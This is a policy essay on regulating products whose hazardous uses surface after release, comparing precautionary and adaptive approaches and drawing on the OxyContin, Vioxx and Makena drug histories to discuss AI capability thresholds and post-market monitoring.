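# Regulating a technology whose hazardous uses are discovered after release: drugs, chemicals and AI

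## The problem and four ways to regulate it

Governments decide whether and how companies may sell medicines, industrial chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They usually make the main decision before many people have used the product, and some of the harm appears only afterwards.

Two painkillers show how differently such harm can arise. Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, raised the risk of heart attack in people who took it as prescribed. Larger or longer trials could have revealed this risk sooner. OxyContin tablets release an opioid slowly over many hours, but some users found that they could crush a tablet and get the whole dose at once. A trial in which patients swallowed the tablets whole would not have revealed this, however large it was.

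A hazardous use is a way of using a product that causes serious harm, whether or not its maker intended or foresaw it. AI is hard to regulate because people can use one model for so many purposes. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that looks back over some forty years of risk management, gives reasons to expect this difficulty. Regulators can measure and limit a danger that comes from a material or a waste product. But when the danger depends on what people choose to do with a versatile tool, nobody can be sure of it in advance, and restricting the tool also restricts its harmless uses. Regulating the users instead means watching a great many people, which is expensive and reduces their liberty. The article places AI among the technologies whose risks depend most on human choices.

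### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, described the underlying difficulty in 1980. To control a technology, people must know what harm it does and be able to change it. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Firms and households then come to depend on it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his account of the result: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, countries had millions of cars on the road before anyone began to clean up the exhaust.

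Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. As Genus and Stirling read him, he wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct at low cost, and he called the cost of correcting a mistake its control cost. Building many small power stations instead of a few giant ones makes it easier to change plans later but loses some economies of scale. AI models differ greatly in control cost. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter or withdraw it quickly, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download.

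The dilemma is milder in some fields than in others. When a new factory process emits a familiar pollutant, regulators already know what the pollutant does. Engineers struggle to predict some failures in nuclear power and civil aviation, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts both as successes because a fairly small number of competent operators can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have done worse where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something already on sale, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer, and where the harm came about through people's behaviour. This classification rests on one scholar's reading of selected cases, and the article concedes that a few decades without a catastrophe prove little about how likely one is. Hazardous uses are still among the harder cases, because regulators learn of them late and control is spread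 among many people.

### The precautionary approach

One response to the dilemma is to act before the hazards are fully known. At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, 172 countries adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under Principle 15, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Lawyers call this the weak form of precaution. It does not specify who has to prove what.

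The strong form of the precautionary principle requires the maker to show that the product is safe. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defines it as a presumption in favour of regulation when a product poses a serious threat to health or the environment, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. Whoever wants to sell the product then has the burden of overturning that presumption.

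Both forms appear in the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission reserves the principle for cases where scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. It wants any measure to be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, consistent with earlier measures and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. It does not reverse the burden of proof in general, but it notes that the law already does so for drugs, pesticides and food additives, which officials treat as dangerous until businesses have done the scientific work to show otherwise. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of the principle and reported that most experts do not think it calls for bans or a reversed burden of proof.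 For products that need approval, though, the strong form is the one with practical consequences, so in practice the precautionary approach means restricting a product before anyone has proved harm and requiring the maker to show that it is safe.

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong form of the principle leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. If a regulator holds back a drug for further trials, some patients escape a side effect and others go without a treatment they needed, so a rule against creating risk counts against the delay as much as against the approval. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some of the risks and miss the rest. They feel losses more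 keenly than forgone gains, trust nature more than they should, and worry most about the dangers that come easily to mind. He notes that Europe has been more cautious about hormones in beef and the United States more cautious about mad cow disease, and he doubts that anyone could rank whole countries by how precautionary they are. He does accept the weak form, as a truism that is useful against people who demand certainty before they will act, and he accepts heavy spending against remote disasters, such as a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths.

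Sachs replies that the strong form already works in American law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews new drugs on this basis without coming to a halt, because legislation fixes which products need proof and what the maker has to prove. A statute can also require the maker to show that the benefits exceed the costs, which brings trade-offs into the decision and makes the maker do the analysis. His other argument is that firms produce evidence when they cannot sell without it. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when Sachs wrote, left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and required no routine risk assessment. As a result, he says, basic toxicity data were lacking for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware and toys.

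Sachs has the better argument on whether strong precaution can work as law, but he adds three things that the bare principle does not contain: a requirement that the threat be serious, a legislature that picks the class of products, and room to weigh benefits. He agrees that strong precaution should not govern every risk, so Sunstein's point that somebody has to choose which risks to look at still stands.

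Neither of them addresses hazardous uses that nobody has foreseen. A maker can carry the burden of proof only for uses that somebody has thought of, and the Commission's version requires that someone has already identified a potentially harmful effect. A company could meet every demand for evidence and still not know what its customers will invent. Only restricting the whole product against dangers nobody can name would certainly cover such uses, and Sunstein's objection is strongest against that kind of precaution.

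### The adaptive approach

The alternative is the adaptive approach, in which regulators allow a product under rules designed to be revised as evidence arrives.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American regulators who do this. They counted a programme only if the government had committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and had made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the re-examination. They began with 32 federal initiatives and excluded more than half, either because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because the changes were only procedural. Six of the 32 were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some other agencies had changed their rules without studying the effects, and some had studied the effects without changing the rules. The highway safety agency, for example,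 published a series of studies of its old rules, but its staff could not identify one that had led to a change.

Five programmes survived, covering air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air quality programme is the most developed. Congress requires the EPA to review the science behind each standard every five years, and an outside committee checks the agency's summary of the evidence. The EPA has often missed this deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits, but the reviews have changed what it regulates. Early rules on airborne particles dealt with visible black smoke. When studies linked illness to smaller particles, the EPA changed its standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits for those under 2.5.

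In aviation, safety reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and has no part in licensing aircraft, so it has no earlier decision to defend. It has issued more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

McCray and colleagues call the drug programme a weak form of the same idea. It relied on busy doctors to suspect that a prescription was doing harm, doubt their own choice of treatment and take the time to file a report. It also gave no systematic information about "off-label" uses, those for which the FDA has not approved the drug. Of the five, this programme is closest to the problem of hazardous uses, and it was poor at detecting unplanned uses of any kind.

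Adaptive regulation is rare. McCray and colleagues found that no agency had promoted it with enthusiasm, and that where it existed, someone outside the agency, often Congress, had imposed it. Officials worried about seeming to flip-flop, about the cost of reopening old questions, and about the fairness of enforcing a rule that might soon change. Companies like stability too. In *Some Considerations in The Design of Adaptive Policies*, Morgan recalls briefing an industry group on a plan to regularly review the rules for storing carbon dioxide underground. American firms had complained for years about inflexible regulation, yet the group asked for a fixed rule that it could plan around. It accepted the plan after hearing that in most cases the revised rules would apply only to new permits. That arrangement is sensible for a storage site, but it would be a bad one for a product with a newly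 discovered hazardous use, because the product already on sale is causing the harm.

The best argument for planned review is that if everyone treats a rule as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for research into whether it was right, whereas a scheduled review creates a moment when people will want the evidence. Five programmes out of 32 is weak evidence for this, and McCray and colleagues gathered their cases informally and from one country, but the five programmes do show that planned review is possible.

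*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a September paper from George Washington University, goes further and recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies, because information is scarce at first and the technology keeps changing. It adds special measures for extreme risks, meaning outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad. It says regulators should specify those outcomes and work through scenarios in advance. Trial and error works badly when the first error could be a catastrophe. The paper also covers "reactive" risks, where people respond to a rule by getting round it, and advises regulators to prepare to cope with some harm as well as to prevent it. Many hazardous uses pose this kind of risk, because people who lose one route look for another.

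*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI that generates text and images, and lists insufficient oversight among the dangers of this approach. A regulator who can tighten a rule later may find it easy to leave it loose now.

Regulators can combine precaution with adaptation, because deciding what to do before there is good evidence is separate from deciding how to change course afterwards. Precautionary measures under the Commission's communication are provisional. They stay in force while the science is inconclusive and the risk too high, and officials must review them as research advances. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health similarly let a country restrict a product on insufficient evidence, but the country must then seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. Sunstein also proposes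 matching the response to the strength of the evidence, with more research when the signs of harm are weak, public disclosure when they are stronger, and controls when they are stronger still.

### The four instruments

Regulators have four main instruments for putting these approaches into practice. The simplest is a threshold set before release. For AI, this may be a level of measured ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model (a capability threshold), or an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply (a compute threshold). Post-market surveillance, called post-market monitoring in EU AI rules, means collecting and acting on evidence of harm once a product is in use. A sunset clause ends a rule or permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Under adaptive licensing, a regulator first permits limited use on early evidence, then widens,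 narrows or withdraws the permission as evidence grows.

| Instrument | What starts it | Who must produce the evidence | What happens if nobody learns anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before release | A measurement that reaches a set level | Usually the maker, by testing | The first classification stands, right or wrong |
| Post-market surveillance | Signs of harm in use | Makers, regulators and people who see the harm | The product stays on sale unchanged |
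| Sunset clause | A date | Whoever wants the rule or permission to continue | The rule or permission ends |
| Adaptive licensing | An application on early evidence | The maker, as a condition of wider use | Use stays limited |

The last column matters especially for hazardous uses, because nobody may be looking for them at the time of release. A sunset clause takes a product off the market if it ends a permission, but lifts the limits on the product if it ends a restriction. Sunsets also don't always happen on time. Morgan gives the example of American tax breaks for wind and solar plants, and warns that once a policy has created a group of beneficiaries, letting it expire becomes politically very difficult.

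### How an AI model can do more after release

A new hazardous use of a drug often involves a new way of taking it, while a new hazardous use of an AI model often involves new software or prompts used with an unchanged model.

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Most people use one in a chat window, where they type a request and read the answer. A prompting technique is a way of wording the request that improves the model's answer, such as including worked examples or telling the model to check its answer before giving it.

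Software can also send the requests instead of a person. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory, planning steps or other agents to work with (an agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps). When someone uses a bare chat window to look for a security flaw in a program, the model reads the code and offers a guess. A scaffold runs the program with the input the model suggested, sends back the error message, prompts the model to try again, and keeps notes on what has failed. It may do this hundreds of times, or set several copies of the model to work on different parts of the code. This uses more inference compute, the computing power spent running a model rather than training it. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, but only the scaffold lets it test its guesses.

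Elicitation means trying different prompts, scaffolds and larger amounts of computing power to get a model to show the full extent of what it can do. Before release, a developer has limited time and whatever scaffolds its staff have built. After release, anyone with access can keep trying for as long as they like. Success in a test therefore shows that a model can do something, but failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right method.

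Developers can allow for this by keeping a safety margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold, to cover error and later gains. Chemical regulators have long applied a similar safety factor when they set the acceptable daily intake for a substance. It covers differences between animals and humans and between one person and another, and regulators make it larger when the data are poorer. Toxicologists have a long record of such differences. For AI, the margin has to cover scaffolds that nobody has written yet, and the closest thing to a record is how much more capable past models became after release.

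## OxyContin: a misuse invented by users, and what drug surveillance caught

The FDA approved OxyContin on 12 December 1995 for moderate to severe pain, based on two clinical trials. Doctors had prescribed its active ingredient, oxycodone, for decades, but OxyContin released it slowly, which let the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, put twelve hours' worth into one tablet.

Jenkins (2002), then head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told the Senate that reviewers had expected OxyContin to be abused less than other opioids, because a drug that the body absorbs slowly gives no immediate rush. They relied partly on the record of MS Contin, a slow-release morphine that Purdue had sold for years without significant reports of abuse. The approved label therefore included a statement that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". In its defense, Purdue Pharma (2017) quoted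 the employee who handled the label, who testified that the FDA added this sentence without being asked.

The FDA also knew that crushing a tablet and injecting the contents could kill, and the label warned against it. According to Jenkins, nobody suggested that the practice would become widespread. The agency misjudged how many people would do it, though it had some reason to worry. *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* notes that people already knew in 1996 that crushing a tablet freed 68% of its oxycodone. In the 1970s, drug users had learned to crush and inject another painkiller, Talwin, and its maker responded in 1982 by adding a substance that blocked the high. GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), an investigation by Congress's auditors, suggested that the OxyContin label's warning to patients not to crush the tablets had inadvertently shown others how to misuse them.

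### Fifteen years from approval to a harder tablet

Doctors wrote about 317,000 OxyContin prescriptions in 1996 and 5.9 million in 2000. In early 2000, newspapers and broadcasters in several states began reporting that people were crushing the tablets and snorting or injecting the powder. By then the practice was well established. According to FDA figures, about 400,000 people admitted to using OxyContin non-medically in 1999, 1.9 million in 2002 and 2.8 million in 2003.

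Official data were slow to show the misuse of OxyContin. The main national system for tracking drug abuse collected records from emergency departments in 21 metropolitan areas and from medical examiners in 42. It could not produce estimates for rural areas, where the OxyContin problem began. It also usually did not record brand names, and its figures arrived about a year late. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) relied mainly on information from its field offices.

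Purdue had much better information. Its sales representatives received daily reports on which doctors prescribed OxyContin and how often, and used them to decide whom to visit. GAO found that the company did not tell its staff to look for warning signs, such as a doctor with many patients who paid in cash, until autumn 2002. Within a year it had referred 39 doctors and other health workers to the authorities. Companies that run AI models on their own servers similarly hold records of what their customers do.

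In July 2001 the FDA and Purdue Pharma changed the label. They added a boxed warning, the strongest kind the FDA uses, and replaced the statement that crushing "could lead" to a "potentially toxic" dose with one that it "leads" to a "potentially fatal" one. They also narrowed the approved use to patients who need pain relief around the clock for an extended period. Purdue told doctors about the changes in its *Important Drug Warning* (2001) and stopped selling its largest tablet, at 160 milligrams. It also tried to predict which counties would see abuse next, but gave up in 2002 after concluding that nearly two-thirds of the counties it had picked had none. Prescriptions levelled off at about 7.2 million a year, but non-medical use kept rising, as might be expected, since people who crush tablets to get high do not follow the label.

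Changing the tablet took much longer. Jenkins told the Senate in February 2002 that Purdue was working on a version containing a substance that would block the opioid if someone crushed the tablet. He warned that the work could take several years and that the new version would expose ordinary patients to a drug they did not need. The version that went on sale in August 2010 was instead hard to crush, and turned gummy rather than powdery.

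Technical difficulty explains only part of this delay. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) draws on internal company documents released through lawsuits and finds that Purdue pursued the new tablet mainly to protect its sales. In January 2004 a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce its OxyContin patents against Endo, a rival that wanted to sell a cheaper generic copy. Purdue then looked for a partner with crush-resistant technology. Its consultants at McKinsey doubted that a new patent would be worth much unless the FDA required every oxycodone product to resist abuse, since rivals could keep selling the old kind. Purdue slowed the project after winning on appeal in 2006, then resumed it after Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in 2007.

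The archive is incomplete, and DiMario and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out other explanations. The FDA's review also accounts for part of the delay. Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, write that Purdue applied for approval of the new tablet less than six months after it pleaded guilty, in May 2007, to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks. The FDA approved the tablet in April 2010.

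| Date | What happened | Time since approval | Evidence at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | FDA approves OxyContin | None | Two trials; the record of MS Contin |
| Early 2000 | News reports of crushing | About 4 years | Local reports; no reliable national data |
| July 2001 | Boxed warning | 5½ years | Reports of addiction, overdose and death from several states |
| August 2010 | Hard-to-crush tablet replaces the original | Over 14½ years | National surveys and death records |
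| April 2013 | FDA refuses generic copies of the original | Over 17 years | Data on the new tablet |

The first reports of misuse came four years after approval, and a tablet that was hard to crush came more than ten years after those reports.

### Where the users went

The new tablet worked as intended, and non-medical use of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, heroin deaths in the United States more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. Two groups of economists tried to find out whether the fall in OxyContin misuse caused the rise in heroin deaths.

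Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. The tablet changed everywhere at once, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed its effect with everything else that happened around 2010. They reasoned that the change should matter most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They took each state's rate of misuse between 2004 and 2009 from a large household survey, and the rates ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. They then used death certificates from 1999 to 2013 to see whether deaths changed more in states with more misuse.

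Before 2010, heroin death rates were almost the same in states with high and low OxyContin misuse, and moved together. From 2011 they rose faster where misuse had been higher. In the main estimate, one extra percentage point of initial misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013. No two states differed by a full point, but a typical difference between states (one standard deviation) was associated with 0.5 more deaths per 100,000, compared with an average of about 1.06 before the change. When Alpert and colleagues allowed for misuse of painkillers in general, the estimated effect of OxyContin misuse was larger. They calculate that the new tablet may account for as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Their comparison measures only how states differed from one another, so to get this national figure they have to assume that a state with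 no OxyContin misuse would have seen no effect.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (a 2018 working paper, published in a journal in 2019), Evans, Lieber and Power looked for the month when trends in opioid prescriptions and heroin deaths changed. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then picked the month at which the two curves differed most clearly. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue switched to the reformulated tablets, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a significant downturn at that time.

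They also sorted states into four groups by how much oxycodone pharmacies and hospitals had received and how many people had died from heroin in 2008 and 2009. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states that were high on both counts, where many people misused pills and dealers were easy to find. Deaths from heroin and opioids combined grew more slowly after the change in the other three groups, but not in the states that were high on both.

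Neither team found that the new tablet reduced overdose deaths overall. Evans and colleagues write in their summary that a heroin death replaced each opioid death prevented, but their analysis supports only the weaker claim that the data cannot rule out one-for-one replacement.

The main challenge to both studies concerns generic oxycodone. A court case brought by the *Washington Post* led to the release of records of every pain pill sold in the country from 2006 to 2014. These records let Zhang and Guth separate OxyContin from its generic competitors, which earlier researchers could not do. OxyContin made up only 3% of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, and about 20% of the total by strength. In metropolitan areas with high OxyContin misuse, they estimate that extra sales of generic oxycodone replaced 68% of the extra fall in OxyContin sales. They reproduced the earlier result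 on heroin deaths when they left generic oxycodone out of their analysis, but the effect of OxyContin disappeared when they included it. They also found that heroin deaths grew about equally fast where OxyContin sales had fallen a lot and where they had fallen little.

Their evidence is strong on pill sales and weaker on heroin. People misused OxyContin and generic oxycodone in much the same places, so it is hard to separate their effects in the data, and in the year-by-year analysis neither has a statistically significant effect on heroin deaths. They also accept that some OxyContin users switched to heroin. Generic pills do not explain why heroin deaths began to rise in the month after Purdue changed its tablet. The change probably pushed some people towards heroin, but 80% looks too high an estimate of its share of the rise in heroin deaths.

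The disagreement is about which substitute people chose, but either answer implies that making one product harder to misuse reduces harm only if its users cannot easily get something as dangerous or worse. In Evans and colleagues' study, this depended on the local heroin market, which neither Purdue nor the FDA controlled. The ten-year delay made substitution easier. OxyContin made up 68% of all oxycodone by weight in 2002 but only 18% in 2006, after Purdue had lost its patent case and cheaper versions had spread. A crush-resistant tablet would have covered most of the oxycodone supply in 2002. By 2010 it covered only a small part, and people who wanted to crush pills had plenty of others to choose from.

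Both studies measure what happened in the first few years, mostly to people who were already misusing opioids. They cannot show whether the new tablet kept others from starting to misuse them, an effect that would take longer to appear in death records.

In April 2013 the FDA blocked one substitute by refusing to accept generic copies of the original OxyContin. FDA officials had decided that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, because the new tablet gave the same pain relief. The decision also suited Purdue, whose new tablet would not have to compete with cheap versions of the old one. Ordinary fast-release oxycodone stayed on sale.

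### How voluntary reports become a signal

The FDA had a national system for reporting drug harms throughout this period. Doctors, pharmacists and patients can report harm they suspect a drug caused, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. Analysts cannot calculate a rate of harm from these reports because they do not know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported. Instead, they use a disproportionality calculation to check whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

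Suppose the database holds these reports (the numbers are invented):

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Suppose liver failure makes up 20 of the 1,000 reports about drug X, or 2%, and 500 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs, or 0.5%. The ratio of the two percentages is 4. Analysts often investigate when the ratio is 2 or more, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation, so they would look into drug X. The ratio does not mean that drug X makes liver failure four times as likely, because doctors may be reporting it more often for other reasons, for example because they have read about it in the news.

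The method works best for rare, striking harms, because a doctor who sees one wonders what caused it. It works badly for common ones. Suppose drug X raises the risk of heart attack among older patients. Their doctors expect some heart attacks and attribute most to age or existing disease, so few send a report. If heart attacks make up 3% of the reports about drug X and 2.5% of the reports about other drugs, the ratio is 1.2, which is too low to prompt an investigation.

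Misuse is even harder to find this way. A person who buys OxyContin from a dealer and crushes it has no prescribing doctor to file a report and good reason not to file one themselves. The database may record an overdose only as an opioid death, without showing how the person took the drug. McCray and colleagues criticized the system for giving no systematic information about unapproved uses, and that criticism applies even more strongly to illegal ones.

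Investigators have had more success looking where users talk to each other. After the 2010 change, *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions* reviewed 19,659 online posts about OxyContin over about three years. Of the 5,677 that concerned the new tablet, 825 included a method for defeating its protection, and 498 contained evidence of a method that could work. Discussion of such methods declined over the period, which suggests that few people found an easy one. This kind of surveillance can detect a new misuse without waiting for someone to be hurt and a doctor to make the connection.

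### Vioxx: a side effect that trials exposed

Vioxx (rofecoxib) went on sale in 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. It increased the risk of heart attack and stroke, a common kind of harm that voluntary reports rarely reveal. Randomised trials provided the conclusive evidence.

Merck had designed the VIGOR trial to show Vioxx's benefit to the stomach. About 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or naproxen, an older painkiller. Those on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach and gut problems, but around 0.4% of them had a heart attack, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. When the results came out in 2000, either Vioxx harmed the heart or naproxen protected it, as aspirin does. Merck favoured the second explanation, but the trial had no placebo group, so it could not distinguish between the two.

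Merck's APPROVe trial compared Vioxx with a placebo in about 2,600 people to test whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Those on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events for every 100 people treated for a year, against 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after approval and four years after the VIGOR trial. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues used medical records from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital group, to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

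A trial like APPROVe would not have caught the crushing of OxyContin, but the drug's history resembles that of Vioxx. Strong warning signs of both dangers appeared in 2000, and most of the harm that an earlier response could have prevented came in the following years, while companies and regulators argued about what the evidence meant and what to do.

### The powers Congress added in 2007

The law caused some of that delay. Before 2007 the FDA could ask a company to change a drug's label or study a risk after approval, but in most cases it could not require the company to do so. Its main threat was to withdraw the drug, which was slow and would also take the drug from patients who benefited. The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, and the new label warning about heart risks did not appear until April 2002.

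The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which became law in September 2007, gave the FDA several intermediate powers. It can order a company to change a label when new safety information appears, and the company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. It can require a study after approval only if it finds that voluntary reports and routine analysis of health records will not be enough, and it can require a new clinical trial only if a less demanding study will not be enough. Companies that refuse face fines. The FDA can also require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, a plan of safety measures such as special training for doctors or restrictions on who may dispense a drug.

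The agency had already imposed restrictions of this last kind in 1998, when it approved Actiq, a fentanyl lozenge that looks like a lollipop, with limits on its distribution, partly to prevent abuse. Regulators could act on misuse that they could foresee. The 2007 act made it easier to impose such limits after approval, but the FDA did not approve a plan for long-acting opioids as a class until July 2012. That plan required manufacturers to offer training, but doctors did not have to take it.

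The act also required the FDA to build a system for analysing health records on a large scale, which became Sentinel. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own data and convert them to a common format. The FDA sends them all the same program, and they run it and return only summary results. Analysts can compare people who have just started one drug with similar people who have just started another, and count how many in each group go to hospital with a heart attack. Unlike voluntary reports, the records show how many people filled a prescription, so analysts can calculate a true rate. Sentinel might have revealed the danger of Vioxx much sooner. It would have done less for OxyContin, because the records show who collected a prescription but not who took the tablets.

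Required studies can investigate dangers that records miss, but they take years. In 2013 the FDA ordered makers of long-acting opioids to study addiction and overdose among long-term patients. It didn't change opioid labels in response to the results until 2025, when it acknowledged that it had approved OxyContin without data to support long-term use in many of the types of patients who later received it. Many drugs have no such requirement. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the 110 new drugs approved between 2009 and 2012 had no required or promised clinical study after approval.

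The 2007 act left the slow procedure for withdrawing a drug largely unchanged, as the case of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, later showed.

### How often dangers appear after approval

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted three kinds of event: withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning, and a public safety warning from the FDA. They found 123 events, affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). Only three drugs were withdrawn. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. Events were more common among psychiatric drugs, drugs the FDA had approved early on limited evidence, and drugs it had approved close to its deadline for a decision.

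More recent figures cover narrower groups. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved early between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Most of these actions added ordinary warnings to a label, which Downing and colleagues did not count, so the two percentages are not comparable. Only 6 of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons. For antibody drugs, *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* reports new boxed warnings at a rate of 3.4% a year. In most cases the FDA had already issued a milder warning of the same danger.

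These figures include only dangers that someone noticed and the FDA acted on, so a drug with no recorded safety event may be safe or may have dangers that were missed. OxyContin would have had no safety event by this measure until July 2001, by which time millions of people had taken it and hundreds of thousands had misused it.

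## Makena: approving a drug early and withdrawing it later

Drugs that the FDA approves early on limited evidence tend to have more safety problems after approval than other drugs. Since 1992, the FDA has accepted this risk through a scheme called accelerated approval, which covers drugs that treat serious conditions and meet a need that existing treatments do not.

Normally the FDA expects two sound trials showing that a drug is effective. Under accelerated approval, the company can instead show that the drug improves a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For cancer drugs the substitute is often tumour size, because researchers can see a tumour shrink long before they know whether patients live longer. In return, the company must complete a confirmatory trial to test whether patients benefit. If that trial fails, the FDA may, but is not required to, withdraw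 the drug through a procedure meant to be quicker than the usual one.

As soon as the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, doctors can prescribe it as they would any other, and the approval does not limit how many patients can take it.

### A trial that approval made harder to run

Makena is a weekly injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011, based mainly on one trial of 463 women, published in 2003. Of the women on the drug, 36.3% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% of those on placebo, and the trial's monitors stopped it early because the benefit looked so clear. Early births were a substitute measure for the outcomes that mattered, death and serious illness among the babies, and the trial was too small to show whether the drug reduced those.

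The FDA required the company to run a larger trial, called PROLONG. It enrolled 1,708 women at 93 centres in nine countries (Blackwell, Gyamfi-Bannerman and colleagues, 2020, *17-OHPC to Prevent Recurrent Preterm Birth in Singleton Gestations (PROLONG Study)*). About two-thirds received the drug and the rest received an injection of inert oil, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which. The researchers counted births before 35 weeks, and babies who died or had a serious complication such as bleeding in the brain.

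Makena made no clear difference to the rate of early births or to the rate of deaths and serious complications among babies. Of the women given Makena, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those given a placebo. In the Makena group, 5.6% of babies died or had serious complications, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

PROLONG produced a less precise estimate than planned because far fewer women in the placebo group gave birth before 35 weeks than the 30% its designers had assumed. The result is statistically compatible with anything from a 29% reduction in early births to a 26% increase. This range just excludes the 30% reduction the trial was designed to detect, but it includes smaller benefits.

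The women in PROLONG had a lower risk partly because so few of them were American. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone*, a review that covers both trials, explains that PROLONG recruited poorly in the United States because the drug was already standard care there. An American woman who joined the trial had a one in three chance of getting a placebo, when her own doctor could prescribe the drug. The FDA had foreseen the recruiting problem and asked for only 10% of participants to come from North America. The United States supplied 23% of participants, and Russia and Ukraine about 60%.

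American professional societies had recommended the hormone in 2008, a year before PROLONG enrolled anyone, so the FDA's approval was not the only reason the trial had trouble recruiting. But the approval must have made recruitment harder. When an FDA committee later discussed a new trial, its patient representative said that if Makena were still on sale, "I would find a way to get it."

### From the failed trial to the withdrawal

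The last woman in PROLONG made her final visit in October 2018. The FDA withdrew Makena in April 2023, four and a half years later and almost three and a half years after Blackwell and colleagues published the trial's results.

| Period | Length | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to October 2018 | 7 years 8 months | PROLONG continues while Makena is on sale |
| October 2018 to October 2019 | 1 year | Researchers analyse and publish the results |
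| October 2019 to October 2020 | 11 months | FDA staff decide to propose withdrawal |
| October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months | The company files its evidence; the FDA decides to hold a hearing |
| August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months | Both sides prepare for the hearing |
| October 2022 to April 2023 | Under 6 months | Written report, final arguments and decision |

The company had 15 days to ask for a hearing and took nine. It then had 30 days to file its evidence, but got an extension and filed in early December 2020. The FDA then took more than eight months to grant the hearing. The FDA's acting commissioner stood aside because she had worked on the case before, and the chief scientist took over. Celia Witten, the official who presided, reports in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023) that she spent more than a year preparing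 for the three-day hearing by settling disputes over documents, drafting questions for an outside committee, and finding specialists to sit on it.

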